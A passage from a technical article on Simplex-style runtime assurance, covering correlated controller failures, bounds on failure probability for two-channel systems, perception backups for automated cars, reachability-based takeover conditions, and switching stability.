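The covariance is positive if situations that are hard for one controller tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Suppose one controller relies on a camera and fails in a tenth of situations with low sun, while the other relies on lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, and fails in a tenth of situations with fog. Low sun and fog each occur in 1% of situations. If they never occur together, the two controllers never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent. But if a tenth of the low-sun situations are also foggy, both controllers fail in one situation in 100,000, ten times the product of their failure rates.

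This version of the model suits a performance controller and a safety controller better, because engineers build them in very different ways. A learned planner may have trouble with an odd-looking obstacle that a braking controller handles easily. But the icy road and the obstacle that falls 20 metres in front of the car, both from the earlier examples, were hard for both controllers. The formula also requires the covariance, which Littlewood and Rushby note is typically unknown and hard to estimate.

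*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification without working together, and the researchers ran each version on one million test cases. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson concluded that a model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level" (quoted by Ganssle).

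Knight and Leveson limited this conclusion to the particular problem their programmers had solved. Some advocates of combining several versions attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about it. The result undermines the practice of calculating a second version's benefit by multiplying failure probabilities, but a second version can still be useful. Littlewood and Rushby read the same experiments as evidence that the benefit can be considerable on average.

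The question has come up again because language models have made programs easy to write. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started experimenting with generating many versions from one specification. Versions from a single model might well share more mistakes than the versions written by 27 people did, so the old experiment is a reason to measure how often versions fail together before relying on a vote.

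It is hard to measure how often both controllers fail in the same situation. If each fails once in a thousand situations, confirming that they fail together only once in a million takes several million test situations. With that many tests, an engineer could measure the pair's failure rate directly and would not need to assume independence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the reliability that life-critical systems require. They also consider the informal arguments for the assumption too weak to make it an axiom.

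### A simple controller that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a legitimate way to multiply one channel's failure rate by a number for the other channel, but that second number is the probability that the channel has a design fault, not its failure rate. One of them had worked in the early 1990s on assessing the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system has two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought they could plausibly claim it had no faults. Instead, it was required to fail on at most one in a thousand demands, which are occasions when the reactor has to shut down. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer might reasonably argue that it has no design faults, although a regulator would want to attach a probability to that claim.

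Let p be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and q the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and the simple channel can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. This gives

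Pr(system fails on a demand) ≤ p × q.

With p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the bound is 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 demands.

The multiplication is valid because whether the simple channel contains a fault does not depend on the demand. A hard demand makes the complex channel more likely to fail, but it cannot put a fault in the simple one. The proof therefore needs no covariance term. Any tendency of the two channels to fail on the same demands is already covered by the assumption that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex channel does.

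The bound is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99% probability that the simple channel is perfect and the pair never fails, and a 1% probability that it has a fault and the pair may fail as often as once in a thousand demands. In a fleet of a million cars that all run the same safety controller, either every car has the fault or none does, so the two possibilities don't average out across the fleet.

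There is also uncertainty about p and q themselves, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If the complex channel fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would affect the simple channel too. Littlewood and Rushby collect all such shared causes in one extra term, C, and pessimistically assume that the system always fails if a shared cause exists:

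Pr(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p × q.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible and cautious value for C, partly because British assessors rarely accept much stronger claims for any system. The total in the example is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it from C. Better channels with p and q both at 10⁻⁴ would cut their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would fall only to about 10⁻⁵.

Littlewood and Povyakalo's alternative rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", avoids the extra term. An assessor who is 95% confident that p is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that q is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 10⁸ demands. This result looks much stronger, but it leaves a 15% doubt, with no limit on how often the system might fail in that case. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later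 extended the approach to a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect", a weaker requirement that more safety controllers might meet.

#### What "perfect" presupposes

Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it never violates the properties that matter for safety, whatever its specification requires. They avoid the word "correct" because a program is correct if it meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. A proof of correctness is therefore evidence of perfection but doesn't establish it. They think thorough verification can support values of q between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴. A single failure in testing refutes the claim of perfection, and engineers then have to replace the channel.

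The braking controller from the earlier example can fail on ice. If the car is meant to drive on icy roads, the controller's probability of imperfection, q, is 1, however good the proof for dry roads, and the bound p × q is p. The argument is therefore useful only under strong coverage. If both controllers have known weaknesses and each relies on the other, q does not lower the bound.

Engineers can still apply the argument to part of the problem. Suppose the safety controller's stated conditions fail to hold in a fraction d of situations, and the performance controller fails in a fraction r of those. Let p now be the performance controller's failure rate where the conditions do hold, and q the probability that the safety controller has a fault that matters there. Then

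g ≤ d × r + p × q.

If d is 0.01 and r is 0.1, the first term is 0.001. With the earlier values of p and q, the second term is 0.00001. In this example, 99% of the bound comes from situations that the safety proof excludes, so proving the safety controller more thoroughly would barely lower the bound. To lower it substantially, engineers would have to widen the conditions the proof assumes, keep the car out of situations that violate them, or improve the performance controller in those situations.

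#### Takeovers that nobody needed

Two channels that can each shut a reactor down make a missed shutdown less likely, but they give the system two ways to shut down for no reason. Littlewood and Rushby analyse these unneeded activations separately, and they extend the analysis to a design closer to Simplex, in which a simple monitor watches a complex channel and raises an alarm. The rate of false alarms is then at most

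M + F × q₂.

M is the rate of false alarms from parts that the monitor shares with the complex channel. q₂ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning that it sometimes raises a false alarm, and F is how often it does so if it is imperfect in this way.

A monitor with a 10⁻³ probability of imperfection already reduces the risk from missed failures considerably. For false alarms, that probability may have to be much lower, perhaps 10⁻⁶, because the monitor introduces this risk and no second channel reduces it. The requirement is looser if a false alarm does little harm, or if tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise one. The strict requirement would apply to the car with a lorry close behind.

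American Airlines Flight 903 had such an alarm in May 1997. The monitoring software on the aircraft, an Airbus A300, treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible and therefore as a sign of a failed data connection. The aircraft was in a series of stalls and was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays for a while as they tried to recover.

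The monitor did exactly what its designers had specified, but the specification was a poor guide to whether the connection had failed. Even a perfect monitor has that weakness. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that how well a monitored property matches the real event has to be measured as a reliability, because the match is better in some situations than in others. This brings back the problem that "possible perfection" had avoided. On Flight 903, the monitor raised a false alarm because the aircraft was in an extreme state, which was also when a false alarm was most dangerous.

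### When both controllers depend on the same sensors

A safety controller that can stop in 25 metres can still only brake for obstacles that have been detected. Suppose both controllers get their list of obstacles from the same perception software, which misses one dangerous obstacle in 10,000. Neither controller reacts to an obstacle missing from the list, so the pair fails in at least one in 10,000 encounters with dangerous obstacles, even if the proof for the braking controller is correct.

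Shared logic can have the same effect as a shared sensor. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the movement of fuel, and the one that the system rated healthier was in charge. It produced the right commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them to the pumps. A simpler device measured the fuel levels independently and could raise a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby trace the incident to a mistaken idea of how to judge the fuel computers' health, which disabled both the main system and its backup. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which could have given a warning much earlier in the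 flight.

#### Perception Simplex

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the safety controller its own obstacle detector. The researchers looked at four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three, the system failed to detect a lorry, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path, and in the fourth, it ignored a pedestrian after changing its classification of her. The researchers therefore concentrated on whether the car detects an obstacle at all. To avoid a collision, a car needs the distance to the obstacle and the stretch of road it blocks, but not whether it is a cyclist or a van.

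Their detector uses an existing geometric algorithm on lidar data. It compares the points that successive laser beams hit, starting with the lowest beam, which has to hit the road. On a flat road, a line from one point to the next is nearly horizontal. If the line's angle changes by more than a threshold, such as 10 degrees, the algorithm treats the new point as part of an obstacle. From the angles of the beams and the height of the sensor, the researchers calculated how tall an obstacle must be at each distance to guarantee that the algorithm separates it from the road. Nobody has managed a comparable analysis for the neural networks that normally detect obstacles.

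This calculation also gives a speed limit. Let D be the distance available for stopping, a the braking rate and L the computing delay. The delay adds vL metres to the braking distance, and the total must not exceed D. The highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

For the back of a car, 0.75 metres high, with braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the guarantee holds up to 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. The same formula implies that D is about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres. The braking car from the earlier sections, at 20 m/s, would be too fast for this guarantee.

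They tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes, chosen at random from recordings by the robotaxi company Waymo. These scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison confirmed that the detector had found 7,402 of them. The researchers examined the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had missed none of them. In 153 cases, the label was larger than the real object or in the wrong place, and in the other ten, the detector had split one vehicle into two.

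They also ran 2,400 simulations of a car heading for a stationary vehicle. They tested three set-ups, running each one ten times at every combination of eight starting speeds (5 to 40 m/s) and ten starting distances (10 to 100 metres). In the first set-up, the ordinary driving software worked alone. In the second, the car braked from the start, which showed the best result that braking could achieve. In the third, the researchers removed the obstacle from the driving software's output and left the safety layer to detect it. At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, the third set-up had the same outcomes as immediate braking. At higher starting speeds, it had more collisions.

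This is good evidence that a separate detector can compensate for the most important perception failure, provided that the detector's assumptions hold. It assumes, among other things, that obstacles stand still or move away and that laser beams return to the sensor. Very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can prevent the beams from returning. Using typical values for how air absorbs light, Bansal and colleagues calculate that a lidar's range shrinks to a tenth in haze and to a hundredth in dense fog, where a range of 100 metres would become 1 metre. Fog also obstructs cameras, so it raises the covariance. The car can stay safe in fog by slowing down, but only if it correctly judges how far it can see.

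The separate detector also does not protect against failures other than missed obstacles. In the researchers' example, a deer jumps in front of the car, and the safety layer brakes if the driving software fails to detect it. Once the driving software detects the deer, the safety layer stops intervening, even if a collision follows, because it cannot determine whether hitting the deer is the least bad option.

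#### Letting the safety layer use learned perception

The Perception Simplex car often brakes unnecessarily because its safety layer has no information about where the lanes are and may treat an obstacle in the next lane as a threat. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the safety layer use lane positions from the learned software. Safety standards normally forbid this kind of dependence on unverified components.

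To work out which outputs the safety layer may use, they draw the software as a graph whose arrows show where a fault can spread. The safety layer may use an output if no path runs in either direction between the component that produces it and the learned obstacle detector. It may not use anything the obstacle detector depends on, such as a shared step that prepares the sensor data, because a fault there could disable both the detector and its backup. They leave outputs that depend on the detector for future work, because using them would create loops.

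Under this rule, the original guarantee survives: if only the learned obstacle detector fails, the car still avoids the collision. The rule makes a difference if lane detection fails at the same time. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault causes an unsafe action directly, f₂ the probability that an obstacle fault does so when no safety layer intervenes, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. When lane and obstacle detection are both faulty, the probability of an unsafe action is

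- f₁ with Perception Simplex;
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex;
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ without a safety layer.

Whether the added risk is marginal, as Bansal and colleagues say, depends on the values. If f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, the three results are 0.2, 0.56 and 0.92. The average effect on safety then depends on how often both faults occur together, which the graph does not show. The graph establishes that neither component uses the other's output, but their faults could still be statistically dependent. In the car Bansal and colleagues tested, one learned model produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. By Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning, bad light or a confusing road layout could well cause both to fail.

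In the first simulated experiment, the learned software overlooked an obstacle in the car's own lane. The car collided in all ten runs without a safety layer, and in none of ten with either Perception Simplex or Synergistic Simplex. In the second experiment, the overlooked obstacle stood in the next lane, and no car hit it. The car completed its route in all ten runs without a safety layer, in one with Perception Simplex, and in seven with Synergistic Simplex. The successful runs took about 15 seconds with either safety layer and 10.5 without one.

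In a separate test with different driving software, the safety layer sent the planner a warning about the overlooked obstacle before overriding the planner. In 29 of 39 runs, the planner found a way round in time. All the tests assumed working sensors, stationary obstacles and correct lane detection. The new design is clearly more useful than the old one, at least in these scenarios, but the experiments did not test the combination of faults in which it is riskier.

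### What failure-free tests can support

Engineers can also test the pair as a whole, which requires no assumption about how the two controllers' failures are related. If the pair's true failure rate is g, the probability that it handles n situations without a failure is (1 − g)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−gn). This probability falls to 5% when gn is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

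Testing 30,000 situations without a failure therefore supports a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, which is about the limit that Littlewood and Rushby consider feasible for this kind of testing. A rate of 10⁻⁶ would require three million situations and 10⁻⁹ three billion, and a single failure would increase the number needed. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* takes a Bayesian approach to a pair of channels, starting with a deliberately pessimistic prior and updating it after a number of failure-free demands. Assessors can use this approach to combine test results with other evidence, but their conclusions depend partly on the prior they accept.

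The rule requires independent trials. The Waymo check found no missed obstacle among 7,565, but these are labels in successive frames, so the same vehicle is counted many times. The miss rate would be below 0.04% if the labels were independent, but if each vehicle appeared in 50 frames on average, the check would cover only about 150 vehicles and the bound would be 2%. In the first Synergistic Simplex experiment, ten runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 26%, and only in that scenario. The case for both designs therefore depends mainly on their proofs, and the tests check whether the software behaves as the proofs assume.

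### Situations that nobody has met

A long clean record may consist almost entirely of ordinary driving. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, addresses a different quantity, the probability that the next situation is of a type not yet seen:

Pr(new type) ≈ N₁/n,

where n is the number of observations and N₁ the number of types seen exactly once. Suppose engineers sort 10,000 recorded encounters into types, such as "cyclist overtakes on the right", and 50 types occur only once. The estimate is 50/10,000, so about one encounter in 200 will be of a new type.

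Of the 10,000 encounters in the record, 50 were the only one of their type. Each of these would have been new to someone who had seen the other 9,999, and together they make up 0.5% of the record.

The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide situations into types. If they distinguish every colour of car and every angle of the sun, almost every encounter is unique and the estimate approaches 1. If they use only "clear road" and "obstacle ahead", it soon falls to 0. Engineers need types whose situations are all equally safe or unsafe for the controllers, but they would have to understand the controllers very well to define them.

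A new type is also not necessarily dangerous, so to calculate how much novelty adds to g, engineers need the share of new types in which both controllers fail. They could estimate this from how the pair performed the first time it met each known type. If both controllers failed in 8 of 800 first encounters, the share is 1%, and novelty adds 0.005 × 0.01, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, to g. That is five times the Littlewood–Rushby bound of 10⁻⁵ in the example above. It is probably too low, because common types appear early in the record and the types still missing are the rare ones, which neither the training data nor the safety proof is likely to cover.

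ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, covers hazards that arise although nothing is broken, such as a camera dazzled by the sun. It divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them, and requires developers to make both the known and the unknown hazardous scenarios acceptably rare. The queue beyond the level crossing is now a known hazardous scenario, so engineers can write a rule for it or keep the car away from such crossings. Before they can do either for an unknown scenario, they have to discover it by driving, searching in simulation or analysing the system's weak points. The category of unknown hazardous scenarios is useful for getting developers to look for them, but it doesn't come with a method for counting the ones they miss. A detector that warns of unfamiliar situations doesn't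 remove the problem either, since it may miss some and raise false alarms about others.

Both the 3/n rule and the Good–Turing estimate assume that future situations will come from the same mix as the recorded ones. Littlewood and Rushby likewise require test cases to occur with the same probabilities as in real operation. Suppose a pair of controllers handles 30,000 situations in summer without a failure, which by the 3/n rule supports an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ on its failure rate. In winter, 5% of situations involve ice, and the pair fails in 1% of those. Its failure rate is then at least 5 × 10⁻⁴, five times the limit, even though the calculation was correct.

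Roads also change gradually. A new kind of vehicle becomes popular, or other drivers learn that automated cars always give way and begin to cut in front of them. The set P also changes when engineers update the performance controller, so the old pair's clean record no longer applies to the new pair. This matters little with strong coverage, but with weak coverage the update may have opened a gap in a situation that the old controller handled. Unless engineers can show that it hasn't, they have to start counting again from n = 0.

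## When to take over if the model of the system is right

Deciding when to take over is easiest when engineers know the machine well. Suppose the sensors are accurate to within a stated error, the model predicts the machine's next state to within stated bounds, and the safety controller succeeds from anywhere in its recoverable region R. The switch then only has to hand control to the safety controller before the machine leaves R, without determining which controller is better.

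### The takeover condition

The switch decides once per control cycle and cannot intervene until the next one. It may therefore leave the performance controller in charge only if the machine will still be in R when the cycle ends, whatever happens in between. Write c for the performance controller's command and w for a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The condition is

f(s, c, w) ∈ R for every permitted c and every w within the bounds.

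If the condition fails, the safety controller takes over at once, while the machine is still in R.

The braking car from the earlier examples needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s. Let v be its speed, b its braking rate of 8 m/s², τ the cycle of 0.1 seconds, and a the strongest acceleration the performance controller can command, here 3 m/s². In the worst case, the car accelerates for a whole cycle before it brakes, so the gap must be at least

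vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b) = 2 + 0.015 + 25.756,

or about 27.8 metres. The car covers 2 of the additional 2.8 metres during the cycle even at constant speed, and the rest allows for the acceleration. If the switch sees each command before it takes effect, it can save that part of the margin. For a command to hold the speed, 27 metres is enough.

Errors in the measurements and the model increase the margin needed. Suppose the true speed could be up to 0.3 m/s higher than measured, the true gap up to half a metre shorter, and the braking rate as low as 7.5 m/s². If all three take their worst values, the required gap grows by 3 metres to 30.8 metres. The braking rate accounts for about 1.7 metres of the increase, the speed for 0.8 and the gap measurement for 0.5.

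Phan and colleagues require the switch to take over whenever the next state could lie outside R, but they also allow it to take over when the next state would have been inside R. Every practical method uses this freedom, because an exact answer is usually too hard to compute. This leads to needless takeovers, which designers can often reduce by using more computing time.

### Computing the condition in advance

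The check that takes the least computation at run time is whether the current state lies in a smaller region inside R. Engineers find this region by shrinking R by the furthest that the state can move in one cycle. They still need R itself, or a part of it that they can prove recoverable.

A Lyapunov function can supply such a part. It assigns each state a number, similar to energy, that falls at every step while the safety controller acts. If every unsafe state has a number above some value k, all states with numbers below k are recoverable, because the number would have to rise for the machine to reach an unsafe one. For linear systems with linear limits, a standard calculation yields both the function and a matching safety controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that no direct method exists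 for nonlinear systems.

The switch evaluates a single formula per cycle, which takes almost no time. But the usual Lyapunov functions produce elliptical regions, which fit badly into box-shaped limits. A circle fills 79% of the square around it, while a six-dimensional ball fills only 8% of its cube. In a machine with many state variables, the switch may therefore exclude most of the states from which the safety controller could recover.

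A barrier certificate is a function that is negative in every unsafe state and cannot fall below zero while the safety controller acts. For the braking car, one such function is B = d − v²/(2b), where d is the gap and v²/(2b) is the remaining braking distance. Under full braking, both shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant and a car that starts with a positive B never hits the obstacle. A barrier certificate doesn't require the machine to settle towards a resting point, so its region can be larger than a Lyapunov function's. Evaluating it takes just as little computation, but somebody has to find it first.

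Engineers can also have a computer calculate every path the system could take under the safety controller from a set of starting states. If every path eventually returns to states already covered, and none of the covered states is unsafe, then all of them are recoverable indefinitely. Programs can't, in general, calculate the exact set of states the system could reach, so they use shapes slightly larger than that set. The errors accumulate, and the proof may succeed only for a region much smaller than the real recoverable region.

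In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) begin with a small region and enlarge it while the machine runs. In their example, a quantity x must stay between −3 and 8, and the performance controller tries to keep it as high as possible. The first proof covers only the range from −1 to 2. When the performance controller proposes a command that would raise x to 4, the program calculates what the safety controller would do from there. The calculation shows that x would come back down, so the program adds the new states to the region.

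When x is 6, a flaw in the safety controller would let x climb past 8. The program searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region, finds "down, down", and adds it to the safety controller as a patch. After one more repair, the region extends from −1 to 8. The program stores each result, so it needs fewer new calculations once the region covers the states that the performance controller usually visits. If the machine's computer is too slow for these calculations, the safety controller takes over for the moment and the program can do the proof later.

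### Reachable sets computed while driving

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, moved the whole calculation into the control cycle of a one-tenth-scale racing car. Every 50 milliseconds, the switch computes boxes covering everywhere the car could be during the next second if the performance controller's command stayed the same. It does the same for other cars, assuming they keep their speed and direction. The safety controller takes over if the car's boxes touch a wall, an obstacle or another car's boxes.

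The program starts with coarse time steps, which produce large boxes and more false alarms. It then halves the steps and repeats the calculation for as long as its time limit of 25 milliseconds allows. More computing time therefore directly reduces needless takeovers. On the car's own computer, the calculation took about 10 milliseconds on average and exceeded the limit in at most 0.03% of cycles. At 20 cycles a second, that is still up to about one overrun every three minutes, whereas a strict guarantee requires that there be none.

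This check predicts whether the present command leads to a collision within a second. Unlike the takeover condition, it doesn't establish that the safety controller could still prevent one afterwards. Musau and colleagues measured how long the small car took to stop from speeds below 1.5 m/s, and then chose one second. For the braking car at 20 m/s, the same check would trigger at a gap of 20 metres, 5 metres too late.

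They tested three performance controllers in simulation: one that follows a fixed path, one that steers for the widest gap, and a neural network trained to imitate the path follower from camera images. The safety controller, which nobody had verified, was a slower version of the gap follower. It was limited to 0.3 m/s and stopped if anything came within half a metre. Each controller drove at three speeds, with two numbers of cars on the track, and with and without obstacles. They ran each combination five times, for one minute each.

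Across all combinations, the cars collided in 81 of 180 runs without the switch and in 22 of 180 with it. The path follower improved most, from 34 collisions in 60 runs to none, and the neural network went from 41 to 12. The gap follower's collisions rose from 6 to 10 according to the figures Musau and colleagues report, although they write that its collisions fell too. All ten occurred at 0.5 m/s in the setting with fewer cars, where the gap follower had never collided without the switch. Musau and colleagues don't explain why. One possibility is that the safety controller slowed the car to 0.3 m/s in front of an opponent travelling at 0.5 m/s.

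In later experiments, a much longer prediction eliminated all collisions, but it also made the safety controller take over far more often. Uncertainty has a similar cost. The researchers allowed the parameters of the car's model to vary by a given percentage and recorded how much of the time the neural network stayed in charge:

| Uncertainty in the model's parameters | Network in charge, car's position known exactly | Network in charge, position estimated from sensors |
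|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 77% |
| 10% | 80% | 73% |
| 20% | 63% | 58% |
| 30% | 45% | 42% |
| 40% | 37% | 18% |
| 45% | 38% | 2% |

A more cautious model has little downside when it allows for parameter uncertainty of up to about 10%. At 45%, with the position estimated, the typical area covered by the boxes was about 240 times as large as with no parameter uncertainty, and the car hardly ever used its performance controller.

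### Checking and storing a recovery plan

Mehmood and colleagues propose Black-Box Simplex, a design that needs neither a precomputed region nor a verified safety controller. In each cycle, the performance controller proposes a command, and the safety controller extends it into a plan by adding commands meant to bring the system to safety. For the braking car, the plan might be to hold the speed for one cycle, then brake to a standstill and stay there. The switch simulates the plan. If the plan is safe forever, the switch stores it and carries out its first command. If it isn't, or if the simulation takes too long, the switch discards the new plan and carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

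The machine starts with a safe plan, the switch replaces a safe plan only with another safe one, and the rest of a safe plan is still safe after its first command. This proves that the machine is always following a safe plan, however badly the two controllers behave. A switch that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem. If the performance controller proposes only recoverable commands, the safety controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the switch accepts every safe plan, then the performance controller always controls the machine.

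A plan has to end in a condition that stays safe without further decisions, such as standing still. For their simulated robots, the researchers required the plan to end with all robots moving in straight lines that never cross. Twelve robots started on a circle and had to swap sides. The switch rejected the proposed plan ten times, and all the robots arrived. No two came closer than 1.724 units, and the permitted minimum was 1.7.

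The second test used a detailed simulation of F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. The performance controller flew each aircraft straight across. The safety controller used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft, which the researchers had extended to handle more. The switch had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet (457 metres) apart.

With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four, the networks alone sent the aircraft on wide detours that kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex allowed much straighter routes and kept them at least 1,600 feet apart. With 15, the networks alone caused a collision, and Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

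The 15-aircraft result shows how completely the method relies on its model. The aircraft flew in the same simulation that checked their plans, with no uncertainty, so a margin of half a foot was enough. For seven robots, the researchers added sensor errors and disturbances, and the check took about 2 milliseconds. The range of possible positions widened along the plan because a stored list of commands doesn't correct for errors on the way. With uncertainty, the check therefore rejects long plans more often.

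Computing time is also a limit for the aircraft. The laptop simulated a single F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated 15 one after another, it would run less than four times faster than real time, so it could check about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. But a 90-degree turn at the networks' strongest setting takes 30 seconds. The group would stay safe on its stored plan, but the switch would often run out of time before it could accept a better one.

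### How switching itself can do harm

Kloos and Majumdar's example showed that two controllers that each work well can fail when they alternate. A pair of small matrices shows why. Let the pair (x, y) describe how far a machine is from its target, which is (0, 0). The performance controller multiplies the state by the matrix M in every step, and the safety controller multiplies it by N, where a semicolon separates the rows:

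M = (0.5, 2; 0, 0.5)  N = (0.5, 0; 2, 0.5)

M halves y and turns x into 0.5x + 2y, while N does the same with x and y exchanged. Both matrices have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, so either controller alone brings the machine to its target. For example, M takes (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), then to (2, 0.25), and after five steps to about (0.63, 0.03). x swings temporarily while M reduces y.

If the two controllers take turns, each amplifies the swing the other has just caused. Starting from (0, 1), M moves the state to (2, 0.5), and N then moves it to (1, 4.25). After two more steps, the state is (4.5, 19.1). The largest eigenvalue of NM is about 4.49, so each pair of steps eventually multiplies the error by about 4.5.

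A minimum dwell time prevents this by requiring each controller to stay in control until its temporary swing has died down. In the example, five or more consecutive steps under the same controller cut the distance from the target to at most 63% of its starting value, whatever the starting state. The system is therefore stable if each turn lasts at least five steps. With turns of four steps, the error still grows by 0.8% per round.

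A Simplex switch cannot apply this rule to both controllers, because the safety controller has to take over immediately if the takeover condition fails, even after one step. The waiting time must therefore apply only to the safety controller. In the example, a turn of the performance controller can multiply the distance from the target by at most 2.12, and six steps of the safety controller reduce it to at most 38%. The product is 0.80, so six steps are enough however short the performance controller's turns are. Five steps are not enough if the performance controller acts for only one step per turn.

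As long as the takeover condition is correct, the machine stays in R even without a waiting time. The growing swings then lead to repeated takeovers rather than an accident. The harm is limited to lost performance and added wear, but it can be considerable. In Kloos and Majumdar's example, a waiting rule restored stability but left the better controller in charge only 6% of the time.

Chattering is rapid switching between the two controllers at a boundary. The performance controller pushes the machine towards the boundary, the safety controller pushes it back, and control immediately returns to the performance controller. With a cycle of 50 milliseconds, this can cause ten takeovers a second. In a mathematical model without cycles, a system can even switch infinitely often without any time passing. Maderbacher and colleagues had to detect such loops so that their proof program would finish.

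The usual solution is hysteresis, which means that the threshold for returning control is stricter than the one for takeover. Phan and colleagues use it for their rover. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, the safety controller takes over if the next state would put the nearest obstacle within 0.41 metres. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which guarantees no new takeover for four cycles. Between these thresholds, the current controller stays in charge. Musau and colleagues instead wait until the performance controller has proposed safe commands for 30 cycles in a row, or 1.5 seconds, which also imposes a dwell time.

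### Why return is harder than takeover

The takeover condition requires a forecast of only one cycle and relies on the safety controller, which engineers understand. Returning control to the performance controller is useful only if it can stay in control for a while, so that decision requires a longer forecast. The performance controller has just proposed a dangerous command and may do so again if the same danger is still there. The forecast therefore depends on a controller that nobody could verify and on outside conditions such as traffic and weather. *Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) points out that the safety controller keeps the machine safe while the switch calculates. The return can therefore wait several seconds, whereas a takeover has to happen within a cycle.

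As long as the takeover condition is right, a premature return is a nuisance and not a danger.

#### Permanent takeover

The simplest policy is never to return control to the performance controller automatically. In the early Simplex designs, the switch disabled the performance controller after an unrecoverable command until a person enabled it again. This rules out chattering and needs no forecast. It suits a factory trying out new software, where engineers want to find the bug before they use the software again. It makes a delivery robot much less useful, because the robot has to wait for a technician after each near miss.

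#### Neural Simplex

Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex design returns control from the safety controller to the neural network and also retrains the network, penalising unrecoverable commands as in their pendulum experiment. While the safety controller is in control, a one-step simulation shows where each command the network proposes would have led.

The researchers started the simulated rover from 10,000 random positions in a field of 12 obstacles. The safety controller took over in 456 of these runs, and the network received about 71,000 updates. They then tested the network without its safety controller from 1,000 starting positions, before and after retraining. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 runs, down from 100, and reached its target in 970, up from 865. Three million additional steps of ordinary training helped less than these updates, presumably because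 the updates concentrated on situations the rover met.

The second case was a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to a patient with diabetes. Its safety controller can only turn the pump off, because nothing can remove insulin already delivered. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The safety controller took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

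Both results are strong, but the rover's obstacles were in the same places during training, retraining and testing, so the network may have learned the layout of that field. The researchers describe its behaviour in new fields as good but imperfect. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on how well the retraining works, because the switch treats the retrained network like any other performance controller.

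#### Dynamic Simplex

Dynamic Simplex plans when to return control to the performance controller. Luo and colleagues model the choice of controller as a semi-Markov decision process, in which a system moves between states after random lengths of time and a decision-maker chooses an action at each change. Here, the only action is choosing which controller drives, and a change is a new stretch of road, a shift in weather or traffic, a camera fault or an alarm from a monitor. The reward for each choice rises with speed and falls with the estimated likelihood of a collision. Decisions to return control also carry a penalty for repeated switching.

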